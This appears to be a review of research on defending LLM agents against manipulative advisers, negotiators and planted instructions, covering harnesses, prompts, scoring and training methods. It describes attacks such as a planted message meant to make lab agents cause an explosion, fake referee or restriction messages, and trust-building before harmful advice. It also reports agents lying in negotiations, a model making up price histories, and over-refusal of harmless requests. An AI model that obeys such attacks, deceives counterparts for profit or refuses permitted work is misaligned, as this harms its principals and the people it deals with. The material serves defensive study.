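In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The early results are mostly small losses. One business, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. These losses probably come more from a lack of customers than from customers cheating the agents.

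## Vigilance through instructions and decision procedures

An owner often can't retrain the model behind an agent, but can change the agent's instructions or the procedure that turns its judgements into actions. A useful change prevents losses caused by adversaries while keeping most of the benefits of dealing with honest partners.

### The vigilance harness

The "vigilance harness" that Robinson and colleagues built is a program that makes an agent act on its own ratings of advice. For each decision, it takes these steps:

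1. One call to the model reads the adviser's message and reports only which action it recommends.
2. A separate call, which never sees the message, rates that action from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).
3. Another call, also without the message, chooses what the agent would do on its own.
4. The program uses the rating to update its trust in the adviser, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5.
5. If the advised and unadvised actions differ, the program compares trust with the agent's skill, an estimate of how often it succeeds at the task without advice. It follows the adviser only if trust is higher.

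Persuasive wording reaches only the call in step 1, which can do little with it except name an action.

To update trust, the program treats a high rating as evidence that the adviser is helpful. If T is the current trust and v the rating, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that the adviser is helpful:

B = T(1 + v) / [T(1 + v) + (1 − T)(1 − v)]

Trust then moves part of the way towards B, and moves further when the rating is more extreme:

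new T = T + α|v|(B − T)

The step size α was 0.5 in the experiments. If the model rates the first advised action at −0.6, B is 0.2 and trust moves 30% of the way from 0.5 to B, falling to 0.41. A rating of +0.9 makes B 0.95 and raises trust to about 0.70. Even a perfect rating moves trust only halfway to 1, so trust cannot exceed 0.75 after one decision.

The shopping and code-merging tasks consist of a single decision, so an agent with a skill above 0.75 would ignore even advice it had rated as perfect. Qwen3.8-27B picked the best listing 80% of the time without advice, so with its skill set to 0.8, the harness would never let it follow the shopping adviser, even though the helpful adviser always knew the answer. This limit comes from the cautious step size. With α = 1, a rating of +0.9 would raise trust to about 0.91.

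### Better than having no adviser?

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a short warning in the prompt that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it seemed correct. The table shows average success over the three main tasks.

| Remedy | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
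| Warning | 48.6% | 75.6% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

When the advice was malicious, the harness raised success by 36.4 points and the warning raised it by 18.1, though in code merging the warning added less than one point. When the advice was helpful, both lowered success, the harness by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6.

Without an adviser, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time. With the harness, they succeeded at roughly that rate whichever adviser they had, so they lost most of the benefit of good advice. If half of all advisers were malicious, agents with the harness would average 70.4%, slightly less than if their owners had blocked the adviser.

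The harness can do better with a different skill setting. Robinson and colleagues also tested fixed values instead of each model's estimated skill. The next table averages their results for shopping and code merging.

| Skill setting | Malicious advice | Helpful advice | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 97% | 77% |
| Estimated skill | 65% | 78% | 71% |
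| 0.8 | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| No adviser | – | – | 67% |

Trust cannot fall below 0.25 after one decision, so with a trust threshold of 0.2 the agent always obeys the adviser, while with a threshold of 0.8 it never does. With a threshold of 0.5 it follows any advice it rates positively, which keeps nearly all the benefit of good advice and still prevents many of the losses from bad advice. This is better evidence than the main result is that the agents' ratings can separate good advice from bad.

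Robinson and colleagues recommend setting the skill value close to the agent's real ability. In these two tasks, however, a value of 0.5 would work better unless more than about 70% of advisers were malicious. That value may not suit other tasks. In web navigation, where even good advice was rated near zero, it lowered success from the 79% that agents achieved alone to 46% with malicious advice and 33% with helpful advice.

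The harness depends on the ratings in other ways too. In the box-pushing puzzles, agents were worse at recognising bad moves, and the plain warning protected them better than the harness did. The harness also used more output tokens than the warning, so it costs more to run.

An adversary might also exploit the harness's memory by giving good advice before harmful advice. Two pieces of advice rated +0.9 raise trust to about 0.83. If the third is harmful and the agent rates it −0.6, trust falls only to about 0.74, so an agent with a skill of 0.7 would still follow it. The advisers in the study were either helpful or malicious throughout, so the experiments did not test this strategy.

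### Asking for evidence

Basta and colleagues tried to improve models' judgement through instructions alone, using a prompt they call evidence-gated revision. If a user only insists, claims expertise or reports that others agree, the prompt tells the model to check its answer again but not to change it for that reason. If the user offers an argument or a fact, the model should rework the problem and change its answer only if the argument or fact holds up. If the user disagrees without giving a reason, the model should ask for one.

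The researchers tested this prompt on three of their seven models, and only Llama 3.3 70B became better at distinguishing right challenges from wrong ones. When users claimed expertise, Llama without the prompt conceded to 97% of those who were wrong and 99% of those who were right. With the prompt, these rates fell to 11% and 38%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often users are right. The table shows how often Llama would make the correct decision.

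| Share of challenges that are right | Ordinary prompt | Evidence-gated revision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 84% |
| 50% | 51% | 64% |
| 90% | 89% | 43% |

The prompt improves Llama's decisions when fewer than about 59% of challenges are right. Much of the gain may have come just from making an extremely compliant model less compliant. Compared with a brief warning not to simply agree with the user, the prompt reliably improved Llama's discrimination only when users cited a textbook.

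GPT-6 Luna, which was already good at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones, became less likely to concede to either. It got no better at telling them apart, and got worse at it when users merely disagreed. Ministral 3B's concession rate barely changed.

This was a hard test for the prompt because the simulated users never gave an argument or answered the model's questions. A real user who was right might have explained why and persuaded the model a turn later. But a skilled manipulator would also have an answer ready, so asking for reasons helps only if the model can judge them.

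Qu and colleagues had models reason step by step, or reflect before revising their answers, when their peers disagreed with them. Neither method reliably reduced harmful changes while preserving helpful ones.

### The security tax

General warnings can also make agents refuse harmless requests from their teammates. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message designed to make the team run a reaction that would blow up the laboratory. The agents could pass the instruction to one another, often in their own words.

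The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One was a safety instruction in every agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. The memories involved unrelated scenarios, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address. Each defence had a passive version, which only encouraged caution or refusal, and an active version, which also encouraged the agent to stop the threat from spreading.

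In a separate test, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how many the agents followed. The table shows averages across five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
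| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The passive instruction prevented explosions in about 10 of every 100 simulations, but also made agents refuse about 35 more of every 100 harmless requests. The problem was clearest with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which never caused an explosion when given the active instruction but accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%.

The vaccines did not have this drawback. With the active vaccine, the same GPT-4o model avoided an explosion in 94% of simulations and still accepted 92% of harmless requests. Perhaps one example of a malicious request gives an agent a clearer idea of what to refuse than a general order to be suspicious. The "tax" in the title therefore applies to the safety instructions, not to every security measure.

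The effects varied between models. Safety instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 less safe, although each result comes from only 36 simulations. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, since an agent could accept all of them and still be a poor teammate. The attacks were also planted instructions with a destructive aim, so the results may not apply to a greedy negotiator whose messages all look like ordinary business.

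### Rules distilled from losses

Wang and colleagues also used examples of attacks, but took them from the target agent's own defeats. After their search found a profitable attacker, they collected the games in which it did the most damage. In the bargaining game, these were games that the target finished with a loss. The target read the transcripts, summarised its recurring mistakes and wrote a short list of rules. The researchers added the rules to its prompt and had it play the same attacker again.

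| Target | Average surplus before | Average surplus with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

The rules stopped the targets from accepting terrible deals, and all six went from an average loss to an average gain. But the rules did not make them strong bargainers. Even GPT-5.2, which did best, earned less than half of the 20 it would have received from an equal split.

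A simpler safeguard, a program that blocked every deal below the target's cost, could have achieved much of this, because no target could then have finished below zero. It would account for at least 13.1 of GPT-5.2's 22.4-point improvement and 25 of GPT-OSS-120B's 32 points. It would also work against any new message, because it doesn't read messages. The rules would still be useful for decisions where no formula shows that a deal is bad.

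The rules worked in the other games too. Average surplus became positive in the trade and the shared project, and the attacker no longer won the item in the auction for almost nothing.

These results come from games against the same attacker that the rules were written to counter. A real adversary could search for new messages that get around the rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the targets still did well against newly optimised attackers in most settings, while a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures for either finding.

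They also report no games between the improved targets and fair partners, so we don't know how much good cooperation the rules prevent. An agent that has learned from a list of frauds might reject an honest claim about a deadline or a budget.

### Scoring team members

An agent that works with the same partners repeatedly can learn from results as well as from its own judgement. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave every member of a team a score, starting at a value such as 0.5. A coordinator takes the scores into account when it combines the members' answers. After each question, a judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each member contributed to it. The program then updates each score:

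new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

Here η sets how quickly the scores change. When η is 0.2, a member with a score of 0.5 drops to 0.45 if it contributed half of a completely wrong answer, but only to 0.49 if it contributed a tenth. An adversary that can hide its influence from the judge therefore loses little credibility. Members never see the judge's estimates, which makes the system harder to manipulate.

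The main experiments used teams of two honest members and three adversaries, all running on small open models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Scoring improved accuracy in almost every comparison with a coordinator that did not see the scores. For instance, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B teams on school maths problems from 65% to 75.5%.

A simple majority vote did even better on the school maths problems, although most of the voters were adversaries. It could succeed because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer, perhaps persuaded by honest members. Like the weak agents in Zheng and colleagues' networks, they were less hostile than labelled. An adversary that never gives up its wrong answer would be a harder test.

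The scores also depend on the quality of the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a model of 3 billion parameters, the Qwen team's accuracy on school maths fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini struggled to judge code. In a sample of 50 coding problems, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while teams using credibility scores solved only 12% or 16% afterwards.

Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge strong enough to fix this might do better by answering the questions itself. Scoring makes more sense when results are easier to check than to produce, or when the outcome later becomes known without a judge. For example, a buyer's agent eventually learns whether a supplier delivered on time, and can use that to decide how much to trust the supplier's next promise.

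## Training agents to resist exploitation

Instructions and harnesses don't change the model itself. A developer who can train the model may be able to make it resist exploitation, but the agent should also keep cooperating with partners that cooperate, and it should not learn to cheat them.

### Rewarding an agent's own score

The simplest approach is naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, which taught small networks to defect. Piche and colleagues tested whether language models, which have human-like habits of cooperation, would also learn to defect. They had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models play the prisoner's dilemma against themselves, with the usual payoffs. The prompt never named the game and called the moves A and B.

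Every model initially scored above 1 point a round, the score for mutual defection, but gradually fell towards it as training removed the model's cooperative habits.

The same happened in Split, a game in which two players divide three kinds of item each round without talking. Each kind is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from poor play to greed. The trained models asked for as much as possible of every kind of item, including those worth only 1 to them.

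Rewarding agents for the pair's combined score avoids this but creates the opposite problem. The table shows how agents behaved in Trust-and-Split, the game with coins and private hands. The last row shows Advantage Alignment, the method Piche and colleagues recommend.

| Training | With a copy of itself | With an agent trained on the combined score | With an agent trained on its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
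| Own score | Both grab the coins | Earns the maximum | Both grab the coins |
| Combined score | Cooperates fully | Cooperates fully | Is easily exploited |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperates | Cooperates | Almost always defects |

### Bargainers trained for profit

Training for profit also affects honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their grocery sales, rewarding it with its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained either the buyer or the seller against an untrained partner, using the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and CISPO. The table shows the changes when the trained side knew both reservation prices and its partner knew only its own.

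| Trained side | Method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Untrained agents had failed to profit from knowing more than their partners, but trained agents profited easily. An untrained buyer had kept 63% of the surplus when facing an untrained seller. Against the seller trained with CISPO, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

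The buyer could have avoided paying more than its limit without detecting any lies. The price is never higher than the buyer's own bid, so a program that blocked bids above the limit would have prevented these losses, though not the smaller concessions.

The honesty scores are harder to interpret. In one sale of salt, a model trained to play both roles opened with nearly the same pleasantries as the untrained model, but the seller asked for $7.00 instead of $5.50. The buyer and seller agreed on $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and the seller's honesty score fell from 2 to 0. The judge saw the whole conversation, so it may have penalized a misleading later message, or it may have treated the high price as a dishonest claim. The scores of untrained partners sometimes fell too, but only by about 0.1, much less than those of the trained agents, so some of the loss of honesty is probably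 real.

Profit training also did not reliably make agents more vigilant. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained sellers became less credulous, but trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by about 0.11 points. This increase recurred in about ten training runs.

Training both sides together does not necessarily lead them to split the surplus evenly. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed. Every deal creates the full surplus, so the failures reduced the two sides' total gain. The paper's main text reports a loss of up to 14% of the surplus for this self-play, but its appendix attributes the 14% to games between the trained seller and an untrained buyer, and gives 8% when both sides were trained.

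Self-play is also limited as a defence because an agent's copy learns only what works against that agent, and both may settle into the same habits. Piche and colleagues reduced this problem by saving earlier versions of their agent and using one as the opponent in about half of the training games. They warn that agents can get stuck defecting without varied opponents.

### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

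Advantage Alignment, like LOLA, is a form of opponent shaping. The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment needs only a small change to ordinary training.

The advantage of an action is how much better a player does after it than the player would do on average from the same position. Let A₁(t) be the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) its partner's. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if A₁(t) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with:

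A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t)

S(t) = γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …

The first term is the agent's own interest, as before. In the second term, A₂(t) is how much the action benefits the partner, and S(t) is how well earlier rounds went for the agent. Older rounds count less, at a rate set by γ, and β sets the strength of the whole term.

Suppose the partner defected in the only earlier round, leaving the agent with an advantage of −2. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, β was 0.5 and γ was 0.9, so the multiplier on the partner's advantage is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × (−2) = −0.81. If defecting now gives the partner an advantage of −3, the second term is +2.43, which favours defecting. If cooperating gives the partner +3, the term is −2.43, which counts against cooperating. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round had been +2, both signs would be reversed.

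Training therefore favours helping the partner after rounds that go well for the agent and hurting it after rounds that go badly. A partner that learns from its own rewards will then learn to treat the agent well. The agent doesn't need a definition of defection, which is useful in games where greed is hard to identify from a single move.

### How well it works

For each game, Piche and colleagues trained eight agents with this method. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with one another and with constant cooperators, and lost only the first round to a constant defector.

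In Split, the agents earned about 86% of what full cooperation would have earned, but greedy players also do fairly well in this game. Each player values one kind of item much more than the other player does, and both value the third kind equally. With ten of each item, full cooperation earns each player 105 or 150 points a round, depending on the value of the third kind, while mutual greed earns 60 or 105. If both values are equally common, greed earns about 65% of the cooperative payoff, so the agents closed about 60% of the gap between mutual greed and full cooperation.

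Their strategy in Split was also less forgiving than tit-for-tat. One defection could lead to lasting retaliation, as with the grim agents in Coins, and this may explain part of the shortfall. In Trust-and-Split, the agents were better at restoring cooperation. In one game, the partner asked for all ten coins although they were worth little to it, and the agent did the same in the next round. When the partner later asked for none, the agent cooperated again.

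The most demanding test was to freeze an Advantage Alignment agent and train a new opponent against it. The same kind of training had taught an opponent to exploit GPT-5 nano, but here the opponent learned to cooperate because greedy play did not earn it more reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the same result with small networks.

However, a player gains little from greed in Trust-and-Split, where this test seems to have taken place. A player that always took all ten coins by lying would average 55 points a round, only 10% more than an honest cooperator earns, while its partner would get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector facing a constant cooperator earns 67% more than it would by cooperating. Mild retaliation is enough to deter a greedy player with so little to gain, but a saboteur could do great damage while losing almost nothing itself.

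The opponent also came from a single method, reinforcement learning on a small model, which can only reinforce messages that the model happens to produce. It might never produce a message that poses as a referee, whereas the automated search by Wang and colleagues did find such messages. Piche and colleagues report that their agents coped with different ways of describing the hands, but they base this on informal conversations with the agents. They also did not measure honesty separately, although the agents could hardly have cooperated so well if they had often lied about their hands.

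All the games lasted ten rounds and had two players, so they don't test whether the strategy works in larger groups, where retaliation can also hurt innocent members. The experiments also don't show that the learned reciprocity carries over to a different task, such as negotiating the price of a car.

### Training when to be persuaded

An agent that reciprocates still needs a way to decide whom to believe. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to judge arguments. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some appealing to logic, emotion or credibility and others yielding or resisting, which produced a tree of possible conversations.

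The researchers gave each reply a point if its answer was right, plus all the points scored by the replies that followed from it. They then compared alternative replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one, which sometimes meant standing firm and sometimes giving in. Standing firm was more often the right choice, so they balanced the two kinds of example.

The table compares this balanced training of Llama 3.1 70B with training on only one kind of example. The last two columns show the model's trivia accuracy before and after a user asked, "Are you sure?"

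| Training | Accepts misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Models trained only to resist did best in a test of misinformation alone, but they were much less accurate on average, even before anyone challenged them, though the three training runs varied widely. Models given balanced training were slightly less resistant and kept their accuracy.

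The researchers also used a test in which half of the challenges were right. With balanced training, average accuracy across three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9%. An agent that never changed its answer would score 50%, so the trained models had learned to tell good challenges from bad ones, but far from perfectly.

Balanced training also helped teams. Before training, when the 70-billion-parameter model debated an 8-billion-parameter one, the team's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first. Training largely removed this difference and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

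Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a trained model changed its answer when it assigned the alternative a higher probability than its own, and that how confident the speaker sounded had little effect. This training should help an agent reject a false claim that scissors beat rock, but it should help much less against a seller who lies about its minimum price, because trivia questions don't teach an agent to judge a speaker's motives.

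Practice with defectors can also teach agents to be too suspicious. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play short prisoner's dilemmas and a short public goods game before a longer one with punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the players' prompts. These groups earned 27.4% less in the final game than unprepared groups. Groups that played the same sequence but received generic advice instead of the lessons earned more than the unprepared groups, so the lessons caused the lower earnings.

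In 62% of the reasoning samples from the groups with strategic lessons, agents expected betrayal because of what had happened in the earlier games. Defection had made sense in those short games, but the agents kept defecting in a later game where cooperation could benefit them. The lessons were text in a prompt, so training a model's weights might have a different effect. Still, a developer who trains an agent against many adversaries should also include enough honest partners and test the agent with new ones.

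### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write down how their models should behave and train them accordingly. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should give weight to, from everyone else in a conversation. If Claude negotiates for one person against an agent that represents another, that agent is not a principal. Claude should also treat instructions in documents, search results and similar material as information, not as commands.

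Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they prove adversarial. This approach to courtesy is close to tit-for-tat, but the constitution doesn't make Claude's honesty depend on the other side's behaviour.

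One of its rules could help an adversary. Claude should be wary of unverified messages attributed to Anthropic or to the business deploying it, but it can be less wary if the messages are requests for more caution. A request not to swear is harmless even if a user falsely attributes it to the business. But in Wang and colleagues' auction, the attacker also presented its lie as a restriction, a ban on bids above 3. An agent that applied the rule too broadly might obey a restriction meant only to make it lose.

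OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these values include honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and does, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A rival negotiator's owner would seem to be among those affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

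OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Another company's agent has no place in this chain, so its instructions should carry no authority of their own. Both AI developers therefore want a model to distinguish the people it works for from everyone else who writes to it, which many agents in the experiments failed to do.

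Written norms do not guarantee that models will follow them. Anthropic acknowledges in its website introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document. The Claude models had the lowest honesty scores in the grocery trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to mislead its simulated suppliers. OpenAI found that its models' rate of compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That test covers everything from safety to tone, so it is weak evidence of how the models treat a rival.

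Adversaries may also be able to exploit a model's concern for other agents. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether five models acted as if other models' welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, and it showed more concern for instances of its own model family, for agents that expressed more distress, and when it had to give up less to help. An adversary can falsely claim to be another Claude model or to be in distress. The researchers did not test such false claims, but developers could reasonably include adversaries that make them when training agents to resist exploitation.
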